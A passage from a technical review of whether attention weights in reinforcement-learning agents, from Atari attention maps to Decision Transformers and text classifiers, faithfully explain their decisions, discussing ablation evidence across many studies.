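Those two medians are the variants' scores on Enduro, where the full agent also scored 275%. Five other games give clearer evidence, because the full agent scored much higher than the variants. In Berzerk, for example, it scored 1,154%, compared with 285% and 334% for the variants. In Seaquest, however, the agent with fixed queries scored 1,436% and the full agent 28%. Mott and colleagues suggest that enemies in Seaquest follow such a regular pattern that the agent has little need to plan its reads. But the full agent scored 547% on Seaquest in the main comparison,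 about twenty times its score here, so results for a single game may be unreliable.

If the queries matter this much, an attention map is only part of an explanation. It shows where the agent read, but the reason it read there lies in the second LSTM's state, which nobody can read directly.

### Scanning and trip-wires

Mott and colleagues watched the maps during play and saw patterns in several games. In Ms. Pac-Man and Alien, bright spots moved along the maze paths ahead of the player, which the researchers call scanning. When the scan reached a ghost, the agent scanned or took another path. The researchers interpret scanning as a form of planning.

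Another pattern is called a trip-wire. In Space Invaders, two spots of attention followed the ship, one on each side. If a bullet crossed one of them, the agent moved the other way. In Breakout, attention was spread around the ball until the ball passed a certain point. Attention then narrowed to a spot on the ball's path, and the agent moved the paddle towards it.

These interpretations of the videos are sensible, but apart from splicing a fake fish into Seaquest, Mott and colleagues didn't alter the games to test them. To check the trip-wire interpretation, they could have erased a bullet just before it reached the bright spot, or moved the spot away from the bullet, and seen whether the ship still dodged.

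Trip-wires also show an advantage of attention maps over saliency maps. The spot beside the ship is usually empty, which means the agent can stay where it is. Blurring an empty patch leaves it empty, so a saliency map made by blurring would be dark there. An attention map can show that the agent was checking the spot even when it was empty.

### Two checks on the maps

Mott and colleagues tested whether the maps match what affects the agent's output by applying the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues to the last frame of a run of more than 200 frames. They measured the changes in the action probabilities and the estimated return separately.

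In the Ms. Pac-Man example, blurring the screen near the player had the most effect on the action probabilities, and this area matched one of the four attention maps. Blurring paths further ahead had more effect on the estimated return, and those areas matched another map. The queries therefore seem to serve different purposes, and someone looking at only one map could miss what determined the action. The comparison was made by eye, without measuring how closely the maps agree.

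Some agreement is also built into the design. The current frame can affect the action only through the four answers, so blurring anything outside the bright cells should have little effect. The match therefore confirms that the bottleneck works for the current frame, but it can't show how much the agent relies on earlier frames.

The other check removed the faint parts of the maps. In each map, Mott and colleagues set every weight below a tenth of the largest weight to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to 1. They then ran the trained agent 15 times with this change and 15 times without it:

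| Game | Score with faint weights removed, as a share of the normal score | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 88% ± 11 | 66–110% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 89% ± 13 | 64–114% |
| Seaquest | 116% ± 29 | 59–173% |
| Space Invaders | 98% ± 12 | 74–122% |

The ranges treat the published uncertainties as standard errors. Mott and colleagues conclude that performance doesn't degrade, and none of the four results differs clearly from 100%. But the test could easily have missed a drop of 10%. The average of the four results, weighted by precision, is about 93% ± 7.

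The test is still useful because it suggests that the agent doesn't depend on the faint cells to play well. Hundreds of faint cells can add up to a lot of weight. If one cell has a weight of 0.2 and 500 others have 0.0016 each, the faint cells supply 80% of the read, although a person would see a single bright spot.

The test doesn't show that the agent needs the bright cells, because it never removes them. The network that receives an answer could ignore much of it, and one of the four maps could be irrelevant to the action. The cutoff is also relative to each map's maximum, so a nearly flat map would lose nothing. Mott and colleagues found that some of their maps were quite diffuse. Finally, the agent could get a similar score while making different decisions, and very different weights might have led to the same decisions.

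### What gets past the bottleneck?

Each cell of the map covers a square of about 8 by 8 pixels on the screen, but its information comes from a larger area. According to the filter sizes in the paper's appendix, a unit in the first layer covers 8 by 8 pixels, the next layer extends this to 20 by 20, and the convolutional LSTM extends it to 36 by 36. A cell can therefore depend on an area of the current frame about 20 times as large as the square it covers. In Ms. Pac-Man, a cell on a pellet could be bright because of a ghost in the next corridor.

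Earlier frames further widen the area that can affect a cell. The convolutional LSTM mixes each cell's memory with its neighbours' at every step. If it uses filters of the same size, information can move one cell per step and cross the width of the screen in about 20 steps. The agent acts on every fourth frame, so 20 steps take little more than a second of play. A bright cell could then contain information about something that was on the other side of the screen about a second earlier. It is unknown whether the trained agent carries information this far, because the blurring test changed only the last frame.

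The second LSTM carries information forward from earlier reads, so an action can depend on something the current attention maps don't show. Suppose a bullet crosses a trip-wire and the agent spends the next five steps dodging. By the fifth step, the four maps may highlight other things, even though the agent is still moving because of the bullet. A person who looked only at that step's maps would look for the reason among the wrong objects.

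Researchers could measure both effects by keeping the current frame and replacing one of the two LSTM memories with one from another moment. If the action usually changed, the current map alone would be a poor explanation of it. Maps may miss such changes. In a robot-control model, *STAR* (2026) found that altering the hidden states left the attention maps nearly the same.

Designers can avoid some of the mixing by applying the weights earlier. In *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, Formby, Wang and Smith (2026) replace the masked pixels with noise before an image classifier processes the image, so its prediction has to rely on the pixels that remain visible.

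### Sharper maps and other masks

A map can also mislead because of how people draw it. In *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2019) built a DQN-style agent with attention over a 7 by 7 grid. Stretching the grid over the screen gives each cell a square of 12 by 12 pixels, but with their filters each cell can depend on an area of up to 36 by 36. They call the localisation from stretching highly inaccurate, so they instead trace gradients from the highest-scoring cell back to the pixels and highlight every pixel that could have affected it. The resulting region is larger and vaguer, but more accurate.

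Pham and Cangelosi (2025), in *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, change the network instead. They argue that overlapping filters shift attention away from the objects it belongs to, and that several cells can pick up the same object. They point to Mott and colleagues' videos of Space Invaders, where the attention on the enemies is too far up and left in one map and too far down and left in another. They also find the maps hard to understand in some games the agent plays well, such as Boxing.

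Their own agent starts with filters that don't overlap, so each cell depends only on its own patch of screen. It then computes a single attention map, multiplies each cell by its weight, and passes the results to ordinary layers with overlapping filters. The maps look much sharper, but the network receives four frames at once, so each cell still mixes information from different moments, and a moving ball appears as a trail of positions.

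Pham and Cangelosi compared the maps by eye and didn't test whether the highlighted objects affected the agent's actions. A map that lines up with objects is easier to understand, but attention beside an object isn't necessarily an error, since a trip-wire, for example, is supposed to be some distance from the bullet.

Their design also has a weaker bottleneck than Mott and colleagues' agent, because it never adds the cells together. If a cell's feature is 5 and its attention weight is 0.01, the next layer receives 0.05, but a connection with a weight of 100 can turn this back into 5, so a dark area of the map may still matter. Faint contributions are much harder to recover from a sum over 540 cells, because the brighter ones are mixed in with them.

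*Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Itaya, Hirakawa and colleagues, 2021) also uses multiplication, but with two separate masks. Its agent, Mask-Attention A3C, has one branch that chooses actions and another that estimates the return. Each branch computes a number between 0 and 1 for every cell and multiplies the cell's features by it. The numbers don't have to sum to 1, so a mask can be bright everywhere. A person can compare the two masks to see what mattered for the action and what mattered for the estimate. Mott and colleagues had to use blurring to recover this distinction.

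To check the masks, Itaya and colleagues inverted the action mask, replacing each number m with 1 − m. Mean scores fell by more than 90% in all six games. In Breakout, the score dropped from 640 to 1.8, close to the 1.2 from random actions. Inverting the mask is a stronger intervention than removing faint weights, and it shows that the agent can't play with the opposite mask.

If an agent fails when its mask is inverted, that doesn't show that the mask had picked out the right regions. A mask with 0.9 in every cell, for example, doesn't indicate where the important objects are. Inverting it would shrink every feature to a ninth of its usual size, and the agent might well fail because its later layers had never received such small inputs. A better control would be a mask from a different moment in the same game, which would have a familiar brightness and shape but highlight the wrong places.

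Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019), in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, added an attention module to a standard network and compared two versions to see how the sharpness of the maps affects performance. The "Sparse" version kept the usual large filters and played about as well as the network without attention, but its maps were coarse. The "Dense" version used much smaller filters and produced sharp maps, but it scored only 866 in the shooting game BeamRider, compared with 6,634 for Sparse.

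The Dense version's lower score had causes besides sharpness. This version had to sum its cells to fit in memory, and it lacked the fixed position numbers used in Mott and colleagues' agent. When Nikulin and colleagues made the Sparse version sum its cells too, its BeamRider score fell to 3,356. Some of the drop in score that seems to come from having a clear map may therefore come from losing position information.

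### Do agents look where people look?

Nikulin and colleagues also compared their maps with human eye movements, using Atari-HEAD, a dataset of eye-tracking recordings from people playing Atari games. They tested five attention designs on five games with three measures of similarity, and none clearly matched human gaze best.

On Seaquest at least, an attention map that resembled human gaze wasn't a sign of a better agent. On one measure of this resemblance, where 0.5 is chance, the Sparse version had the lowest result of the five, 0.45, but the highest game score. The Dense version had the highest result, 0.69, and the second-lowest game score.

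A larger study, *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), found a closer link. The researchers made saliency maps for agents without an attention mechanism by blurring parts of the screen. Because agents reach situations that good human players avoid, they trained a model on Atari-HEAD to predict where a person would look in the agents' frames. Averaged over six games, the correlation between the saliency maps and the predicted gaze rose from 0.17 before training to 0.32 afterwards. During training, the correlation also closely tracked the game score.

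A correlation of 0.32 with human gaze is modest, and more than half of it was present before the agents were trained. An untrained network responds to bright objects and edges, which people also tend to look at, so its attention can resemble human gaze even though its actions have no sensible basis.

Guo and colleagues also looked at frames from just before an agent lost a life. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agents' maps were less like human gaze than usual, which suggests that the agents had missed something important. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the maps were more human-like than usual. In one example, the agent's output was sensitive to both Pac-Man and a nearby ghost, as a person's attention would be, but the agent ran into the ghost anyway. Similar maps can accompany very different decisions, because a map doesn't show how the agent uses what it detects.

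Comparing a map with human gaze measures its plausibility, meaning whether it highlights what a person would find important, rather than its faithfulness to what the agent uses. An agent may rely on something that no person would. Mott and colleagues blurred the screen for their feedforward baseline and found that its estimate of the return depended mostly on the displayed score. A person has little reason to look at the score while avoiding ghosts, so erasing it from the baseline's map would make the map less faithful even though it would match human gaze better.

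Even for people, gaze is an incomplete record of what they use. In *Estimating Central, Peripheral, and Temporal Visual Contributions to Human Decision Making*, Krauss and Yairi (2026) trained networks to predict human players' actions in 20 Atari games. Hiding everything outside the area around the player's gaze removed a median of 35–44% of the networks' advantage over always guessing the most common action. Withholding the gaze data removed only 2–3%. The networks may use some information outside the gaze that the players didn't, but people clearly can see a threat without looking straight at it.

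An alternative is to infer from actions which parts of the screen mattered. Krauss and Yairi (2025), in *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning*, trained masks to keep only what a network needs to predict a player's next action. The masks for human players were sparser than those for agents and closer to human gaze. But a region that helps predict an action didn't necessarily cause it, and they note that there is no true label for a player's internal attention.

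With agents, researchers can change the screen and see how behaviour changes. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) added up the saliency on each object in Breakout. About 60% of a DQN's saliency fell on the bricks, compared with about 20% for two other types of agent. Recolouring the bricks made the DQN fail almost completely but had little effect on the other two. The difference in saliency therefore corresponded to a difference in behaviour, but agents with about a fifth of their saliency on the bricks still scored about the same when the bricks changed colour.

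## What do attention weights over an agent's own past show?

Some agents keep their recent observations as separate memory entries and attend to those. Each weight then belongs to a particular past moment, unlike the weights in an attention map over the current screen, which can't show that an agent is reacting to something it saw earlier. These memories cover only the current episode, whereas the memory in Neural Episodic Control persists across games. In tasks that depend on one remembered event, the weights often fall on that event. In some other tasks, researchers have removed the attention without lowering the agent's score.

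### Remembering a colour in Minecraft

*Control of Memory, Active Perception, and Action in Minecraft* (Oh, Chockalingam and colleagues, 2016) presents an early agent of this kind, the memory Q-network. Its input is a first-person view of a 3D world. An encoder turns each frame into an embedding, and two learned linear maps turn the embedding into a key and a stored value. At each step the agent uses a query to read the entries for its recent frames, then computes Q-values from the query and the result.

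The basic version computes its query from the current frame alone. A recurrent version computes it with an LSTM, so the query can also depend on earlier frames. A feedback version also gives the LSTM the result of the previous read, so what the agent just retrieved can affect its next query.

One of the tasks is a corridor with a coloured block, the indicator, near the start. The agent should go to the red block at the far end if the indicator is yellow, and to the blue one if it is green. Oh and colleagues trained the agents on corridors of 5, 7 and 9 blocks with a memory of 11 frames, then tested them on longer corridors with a memory of 49 frames. The table shows how often each agent reached the correct block.

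| Corridor length | DQN with 12 frames | LSTM, no memory | Basic memory | Recurrent memory | Feedback memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 99.0% | 98.4% | 98.0% | 94.6% | 100.0% |
| 15 | 50.7% | 83.3% | 96.7% | 89.8% | 97.4% |
| 30 | 48.6% | 60.5% | 97.9% | 87.1% | 98.1% |
| 40 | 46.6% | 59.2% | 77.2% | 71.3% | 89.0% |

In the example Oh and colleagues show, the feedback agent put a sharp weight on the indicator frame only when it reached the end of the corridor and had to choose a block. This timing is more convincing evidence than the weight alone that the agent used the indicator to make its choice. If the agent simply attended to unusual-looking frames, it would probably have given the indicator a high weight all the way down the corridor.

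The basic version gives the strongest evidence that reading from memory mattered, although its weights were less sharp. Its query depends only on the current frame, and the indicator is out of view at the end of a long corridor. The colour can then reach the Q-values only through the memory, unless the agent encodes it in its posture, for example by walking with its view tilted up after seeing yellow. The DQN could have done the same, but its success fell to chance once the corridor was longer than its 12 frames.

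In the feedback version, the agent could also retrieve the colour early, carry it in the LSTM's state and read the indicator again at the end without needing to. The LSTM-only agent did poorly on long corridors, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because that agent had no memory to refresh its state from.

Another task shows that an agent can attend to the right moments and still decide wrongly. The agent should go to the blue block if the coloured patterns in two small rooms match, and to the red block if they differ. The basic version attended to both rooms before choosing. It was right 99.0% of the time on training maps but only 69.3% on new ones, where the feedback version was right 91.8% of the time.

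Oh and colleagues attribute the problem to the averaging that happens when the agent reads its memory. If each pattern were a single number, two matching rooms with patterns 2 and 2 would have the same average as two different rooms with patterns 1 and 3. An agent that receives only the average can't tell these cases apart, so the researchers suspect that the basic version memorised the averages for the training maps. The feedback version gradually shifted its weight from one room to the other as it approached the blocks, which may have let it compare the rooms over time. If so, someone who printed the weights at a single step would miss half of the comparison.

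### Beacons, keys and doors

Transformers read the same history many times. The agent in *Deep Transformer Q-Networks for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Esslinger, Platt and Amato, 2022) passes its last 50 observations through two transformer layers, each with eight attention heads that read in parallel. The network computes Q-values at every position in the history. Training uses all of them, but the agent chooses its action using only those at the latest position.

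In one of their grid worlds, the agent sees only six cells at a time and has to find a coloured beacon, then go to the flag of the same colour. In the displayed episodes, every later observation attends strongly to the one with the beacon. In one episode, the beacon was blue but the agent can see only the green flag. It attends to the beacon and to its first observation, which showed where the two flags were, and then backs towards the blue flag.

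This pattern is sensible, but the display omits every weight below 0.2. Together, the omitted observations could supply most of the read, as could the faint cells in Mott and colleagues' maps. The network also makes 16 reads per observation, so any single picture shows only some of them or combines them.

With more than one layer, attention weights can also mislead a reader about when the agent saw something. Suppose the agent sees the beacon at step 5 and is looking at a blank wall at step 20. In the first layer, step 20 attends to step 5, so the vector at step 20 now contains the beacon's colour. In the second layer, step 40 can get the colour by attending to step 20. The second layer's weights would correctly show that step 40 read from step 20, but a reader could wrongly infer that the agent saw the beacon then. The memory designed by Oh and colleagues avoids this because it encodes each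 frame separately.

Esslinger and colleagues acknowledge that researchers are still debating whether attention weights explain a model's output, and they didn't alter the weights or the remembered observations. They did test another readable part of the network by removing the learned vectors that the transformer adds to observations to mark their position in time. In the beacon task, many of these vectors became nearly identical, and the agent did at least as well without them (86% success, against 75% with them). In a card-matching game, where the agent has to remember which card it saw when and where, the vectors were all distinct, and removing them lowered success from 90% to 71%. Both results matched what a person would have guessed from the vectors.

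*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced an agent that learns from recorded games to predict the next action, without computing Q-values. Its input is a sequence of tokens, three for each step: the return still to come, the state and the action. In a new game, the user sets the first return token to the score they want, and the agent subtracts each reward as it arrives.

Chen and colleagues tested the Decision Transformer in a grid world with three rooms. The first contains a key, the second is empty and the third has a door. Reaching the door brings a reward only if the agent picked up the key. After training on 10,000 random walks, the Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time, compared with 13.3% for a standard method that learns Q-values. An agent that imitated only the successful walks did just as well, at 95.1%, so the high success rate doesn't by itself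 show that the Decision Transformer was attending to the key.

The attention display from this task peaks near when the agent picks up the key and when it reaches the door. The display overlays the weights from all time steps of one successful episode, so it shows which events the agent attended to but not when it attended to them.

It also comes from a modified agent that predicts the return as well as the action. This matters because the key is relevant to the predicted return throughout the episode, but not to every action. Once the agent is in the last room, its best action is to walk to the door whether or not it has the key. A weight on the key at that point could explain why the agent expects a reward, but would poorly explain why it walks to the door. The predicted return changed sensibly with events during the episode, which supports reading the weights as explaining that prediction.

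### Why one decisive event is the best case

Attention weights are easier to interpret in the tasks with the indicator, the beacon and the key, because the task designer knows which moment should matter and can compare the weights with that answer. The information the agent needs is also missing from its current view, so an agent that succeeds must have kept it somewhere.

Other moments can't easily substitute for the decisive one, either. A frame of bare corridor contains no information about the indicator's colour, so any weight on it dilutes the signal, and training favours moving that weight to the indicator. If ten frames had shown the indicator equally well, the agent could have put all its weight on one or spread it over all ten, with much the same result.

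In many control problems, the current state contains nearly everything the agent needs to choose its next action. For a simulated walking robot, that state includes the angles and speeds of its joints. Such a task is called Markovian, meaning that the past adds no useful information once the present state is known. Attention over the past can therefore help the agent very little, and training is unlikely to give the weights a clear meaning.

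### Spread-out weights in a hopping robot

In *Decision ConvFormer*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) examined the attention weights of a Decision Transformer controlling Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The agent spread its attention over all 20 steps of its input, with somewhat less on the return tokens. Kim and colleagues found this wide spread suspicious because the task is Markovian.

A Decision Transformer computes its weights from queries and keys. Kim and colleagues trained a version that instead learned a single table of weights directly and used it in every situation. The learned weights were almost entirely on recent tokens, and the agent performed far better. They conclude that the Decision Transformer's spread-out pattern is an artefact of computing weights from queries and keys and doesn't reflect the structure of the task.

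That is good evidence about what the task requires but weaker evidence about the original agent, which may have used the old tokens and played worse because of it. In that case, the spread-out map would be accurate. The new version also shows that the weights may have little to do with individual decisions. Its weights never change, so they can't explain why the robot moved one way in one state and another way in the next.

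In a test more useful for interpreting the weights, Kim and colleagues replaced one kind of input at a time with zeros while the trained agent was running, always keeping the current state. Erasing the past states, the actions or the returns lowered the Decision Transformer's score only slightly. Much of the weight on old tokens therefore seems to have had little effect, although the remaining kinds of token may carry some of the same information as the erased one. In their own design, which replaces attention with short fixed filters over the current and previous steps, erasing either the returns or the past states lowered the score by more than 40%.

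### Replacing the attention altogether

In *Merging Decision Transformers*, Lawson and Qureshi (2023) tried to combine agents trained on different simulated robots. They moved parameters between three Decision Transformers, one each for Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker. The attention parameters, which produce the queries, keys and stored values and process the result of each read, made up about a third of each transformer's parameters.

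Replacing the Walker agent's attention parameters with HalfCheetah's, or the reverse, did not reduce return. Exchanges with Hopper worked less well. When Lawson and Qureshi averaged the attention parameters of the Hopper and HalfCheetah agents, HalfCheetah kept 98% of its original performance and Hopper kept 79%. Kim and colleagues cite the work as showing almost no decrease in performance. That description is fair for HalfCheetah and Walker but not for Hopper, the robot in Kim and colleagues' attention map.

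A successful exchange could mean that both agents had learned the same way of attending to the past, or that neither was using its attention much. To find out which, Lawson and Qureshi replaced the attention parameters with random numbers. In a separate test, they removed attention, leaving only the residual connections that carry each token's own vector forward. A score of 100 corresponds to an expert policy.

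| Training data | Robot | Original | Random attention parameters | Attention removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert policy | HalfCheetah | 89.9 | 90.1 | 90.1 |
| Expert policy | Walker | 109.4 | 109.7 | 109.8 |
| Expert policy | Hopper | 108.8 | 67.1 | 68.8 |
| Medium policy | HalfCheetah | 40.4 | 40.3 | 40.8 |
| Medium policy | Walker | 75.3 | 74.1 | 74.3 |
| Medium policy | Hopper | 76.4 | 52.2 | 52.2 |
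| Both policies | HalfCheetah | 88.6 | 41.0 | 41.5 |
| Both policies | Walker | 109.4 | 84.6 | 86.9 |
| Both policies | Hopper | 108.3 | 77.2 | 74.1 |

For HalfCheetah and Walker with data from a single policy, the agents did not need attention. A heat map of the weights might still have shown a pattern, but random attention parameters would have produced a different map and the same score. It would therefore be a mistake to explain these agents' behaviour by the past moments they attended to.

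The results for mixed data show that the same architecture on the same robot can depend heavily on attention. A likely reason is that the Decision Transformer predicts each action from the state token, while the requested return is a separate token, so without attention the requested return can't influence the action. An agent that learned from both a medium and an expert policy then has no information about which one to imitate. HalfCheetah's score without attention, 41.5, is almost the same as that of the agent that learned from the medium policy alone.

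If this is right, the agent needed attention mainly to read a token from the present step. Chen and colleagues suggest instead that the history may help a transformer identify which policy produced the actions so far. They found that cutting the agent's input to a single step reduced its score from 267.5 to 73.9 in Breakout and from 106.1 to 2.5 in Pong. To separate the two explanations for HalfCheetah, researchers could block attention to earlier steps but leave the current return visible.

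The score on Hopper fell by about a third in every version of the test. This seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that erasing any one kind of past input did little harm. The inputs may carry overlapping information, or the attention may add a nearly constant vector that later layers were trained with. Removing that vector would then disrupt those layers even though it carried no information about the past. Replacing the attention's output with its average over many states would be a fairer test, because the later layers would still receive an input similar to those in training. A large drop after removal is therefore ambiguous, but an unchanged score is strong evidence that the agent didn't need its attention to perform well.

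### Redundant inputs and built-in preferences

*Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the scattered attention to redundant inputs. If the requested return was 100 at one step and 90 at the next, the difference only records that the agent received a reward of 10. In a standard problem, past rewards provide no information about the present state beyond what the observations and actions already provide, so the model needs only the latest return token.

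Wang and colleagues removed the return tokens from the sequence and used the latest return to rescale the transformer's output just before it predicts the action. With medium-quality data for Hopper, the score rose from 68.3 to 99.4. The attention weights, averaged over the first thousand steps of play, also shifted towards recent steps in Hopper and HalfCheetah.

They infer that the agent improved because it allocated its attention better, but a more reasonable-looking attention map isn't necessarily the reason an agent does better. When they kept the original design and just blocked attention to the old return tokens, the Hopper score rose only to 69.1, so most of the gain must have come from something else, probably the new way of feeding in the current return. HalfCheetah's map also became tidier, but its score rose by only 0.5 to 6.1 points, depending on the data.

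Designers can also build a tidy pattern in from the start. De Dios Allegue, He and Oliehoek (2025), in *Learning to Focus*, worked with UniZero, an agent that plans with a transformer trained to predict what happens next in a game. Before the softmax, they added a term to each comparison between a query and a key:

−(d − μ)² / 2σ²

Here d is how many positions back the key lies, μ is the preferred distance and σ sets how strict the preference is. Each read learns its own μ and σ, which start at 6 and 1. At those initial values, a key three positions away from the preferred distance starts with about a ninetieth of the weight of a key at that distance, regardless of what the two keys contain.

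Across 26 Atari games with little training data, a preference for attending at certain distances raised the mean score from 0.13 to 0.23, where 0 is random play and 1 is human level. Hard cutoffs, which block attention beyond a learned distance, lowered it to 0.095. The preference also makes the weights harder to interpret, because a bright band six positions back might reflect an important event there or only the preference the designers built in.

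In Pong, the preferred distances started at 6 and stayed close to it throughout training. De Dios Allegue and colleagues take this as a sign that the distances match how far back the game's dependencies go. But a parameter that stays where it started is weak evidence for that, particularly since agents that started at 2 scored about as well (−6.9 against −7.9, with an uncertainty of one to two points). It would be much more convincing if distances that started at 2 and at 10 had both moved to 6.

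### When the decisive moment has no weight

Even when a task depends on a single event, an agent's attention weights may not show which event mattered if the agent also has another kind of memory. *Blending Complementary Memory Systems in Hybrid Quadratic-Linear Transformers* (Irie, Yau and Gershman, 2025) combines ordinary attention over the last 64 steps with a "fast-weight" memory. Each new key and value slightly changes a single matrix, which the agent reads by multiplying it by a query. This memory can cover a history of any length, but it has no separate entries and therefore no list of weights to print.

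They tested the combination in a grid world where the agent sees a colour, spends 750 steps collecting apples and then has to go to the matching colour. By then the colour is far outside the 64-step window. Even with information passing from window to window through all three layers, attention could reach back only about 190 steps. In one of three training runs, the hybrid agent still chose correctly more than 70% of the time, while guessing would succeed a third of the time. The colour almost certainly reached the decision through the fast-weight memory, so a display of the attention weights would have left out the moment when the agent saw it.

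### When weights assign credit

*Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) uses attention weights in the training signal as well as to read from memory. Its Reconstructive Memory Agent resembles MERLIN and likewise learns to reconstruct its observations from the vectors it stores. Before the softmax, the agent multiplies the similarities by a learned number called the read strength. A higher read strength gives sharper weights.

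In a colour-matching task with a 30-second distraction, the attention weights were on the first few steps, when the agent was encoding the coloured square. An LSTM agent without an external memory did only slightly better than chance when it had to choose.

In that task, the agent sees the colour without having to act. Learning is much harder if the agent first has to find the square, because the reward for looking arrives only at the end. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 10 that comes 500 steps later is worth about 0.07 at the moment of looking. The agent would have almost no incentive to look, and the rewards for collecting apples in between could easily mask this small signal.

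Temporal Value Transport, Hung and colleagues' method, uses the memory to assign credit directly across the delay. When the agent makes a strong read, the method multiplies the agent's expected return at that point by the attention weight on each remembered step. It then scales each product by a constant and adds it to the reward for that earlier step. Suppose the expected return is 10, and the weights are 0.8 on the step when the agent looked at the square and 0.2 on a step when it faced a wall. Before scaling, looking at the square earns an extra 8 and facing the wall an extra 2.

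If the weights were reversed, the agent would be training itself to face walls. Misleading weights therefore slow learning or lower scores, and researchers can measure this effect. They could shuffle the weights among the past steps before assigning credit, without changing the agent's reads, and compare how well it learns with and without the shuffling.

In this method the weights record exactly how the agent divided the credit, which most attention weights don't do. But the credit can still go to the wrong step. For example, an agent might remember a sign that announces a large prize because the sign helps it predict the return. The method would then reward whatever the agent was doing when it saw the sign, even if that had no influence on the prize.

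### Which ablation tells the cases apart?

Attention weights over an agent's past are most informative when a decision needs information that is no longer in view, only one memory entry contains that information, and it can affect the action only through the memory read. The basic memory Q-network in the Minecraft corridor nearly meets all three conditions. The HalfCheetah agent trained on expert data does not meet the first, because the current state was enough to choose an action.

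Removing attention completely is a good way to start, because it is simple and an unchanged score settles the matter quickly. If the score drops, researchers still have to find out whether the agent used the particular moment that received a high weight. In the beacon task, they could do this with a swap:

1. Record two episodes that are identical up to the choice of flag, except that the beacon is green in one and blue in the other.
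2. In the green episode, just before the agent chooses a flag, replace the beacon's key and stored value with those from the blue episode. In a transformer, do this in every layer.
3. Check whether the agent now goes to the blue flag.
4. As a control, swap an entry that had a low weight.
5. Separately, change the beacon to blue in the original observation and recompute everything that came after it.

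If the agent changes flags in step 3 but not in step 4, the high weight pointed to the information that decided the choice. If the agent changes flags only in step 5, it used the beacon but got the colour from elsewhere, such as an LSTM's state or a later entry that already contained the colour. If the agent never changes flags, the colour didn't affect the choice, however bright the beacon looked in the display.

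Swapping an entry is better than deleting it here, because deletion would redistribute its attention weight among the other entries. Swapping in a beacon of another colour keeps the memory realistic and changes only the fact in question.

In a task like Hopper, there may be no single moment to swap. Researchers could instead replace everything before the current step with the history from another episode and check whether the agent's next action changes.

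## Can the weights change while the decision stays the same?

The weights can often change while the decision stays the same. Some simulated robots moved just as well after researchers randomised their attention parameters. Similar results in language processing had already started a dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's decisions. The i-DQN's stored values are fixed, which constrains its weights, but infinitely many sets of weights still give the same Q-value.

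### The dispute over text classifiers

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested models that classify texts, for example by whether a film review is positive. An encoder, usually an LSTM that reads in both directions, turns each word into a vector. The model then takes an average of these vectors, weighted by attention, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. People often highlighted the words with the highest weights and treated them as the reasons for the prediction.

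Jain and Wallace first compared attention with other measures of a word's importance. They ranked the words by attention weight, by gradient, and by how much deleting each word changed the output. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, attention had an average τ of 0.37 with the gradients and about 0.30 with deletion. On posts about baseball or hockey, its τ with the gradients was only about 0.1. Gradients and deletion generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention.

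Jain and Wallace then shuffled each text's weights among its words 100 times. The model gave one review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and shuffling typically changed this by 0.006. Finally, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while hardly changing the output. In the same review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones highlighted "was", but the prediction was still 0.01. They argue that the two words can't both be responsible for the prediction.

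One exception was a model that detected diabetes from hospital records. Changing its weights did change its positive predictions, probably because a few words were decisive. Attention also agreed much better with the gradients when the encoder processed each word separately, with a τ of about 0.65 on film reviews. Jain and Wallace suspect that the LSTM weakens this agreement by mixing information from the whole text into every word's vector.

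Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, reply that attention can be one explanation without being the only one. They also object that Jain and Wallace chose the alternative weights separately for each text, bypassing the part of the model that computes attention, so a trained model might never produce such weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained new models to copy the original model's predictions while attending differently. They succeeded, but it was harder than searching for new weights one text at a time had suggested. On film reviews, one new model's predictions differed from the original's by an average of only 0.014, while its weights differed by 0.41 out of a maximum of 0.69. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that this should make researchers cautious about treating attention as the only faithful explanation of a prediction.

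They also tested whether the models needed learned attention weights. On news articles, giving every word the same weight barely lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1), from 0.964 to 0.960. A task where learned weights make so little difference can't settle the dispute. On the diabetes task, equal weights lowered the score more, from 0.775 to 0.706.

In another test, they gave the weights to a simpler model that sees each word without its context. On the diabetes task, it scored 0.753 with the original model's weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.503 with weights from a model trained to attend differently. The original weights therefore contain information about which words matter for the task. But they could help a simpler model even if the original model's predictions hardly depended on them.

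If a second model attends differently, the task doesn't determine the weights, but the first model's weights might still describe the first model accurately. Changing the weights inside one model tests whether its output depends on them, and in the film review it hardly did. The word "waste" may still have decided the prediction, because the LSTM could have carried its meaning into the vector for "was".

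### Why the weights could move so freely

Tutek and Šnajder (2020) explain the result with algebra in *Staying True to Your Word*. The final layer is linear, so its output is the weighted average of the outputs that the word vectors would give on their own. Suppose three vectors would give −4.5, −4.6 and −4.7, which all correspond to a probability of about 0.01. Any set of weights then also gives a probability of about 0.01. They found that in standard models, most words gave nearly the final prediction on their own.

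Their remedy is to add a training penalty that keeps each word's vector after the LSTM closer to its original embedding. On film reviews, shuffling the weights then lowered the F1 score by 43 points, compared with 13 in the standard model. With unshuffled weights, the penalty lowered the score only from 88.3 to 87.1 out of 100. The larger drop from shuffling shows that the output depended more on the weights, but a high weight may still mark the wrong word.

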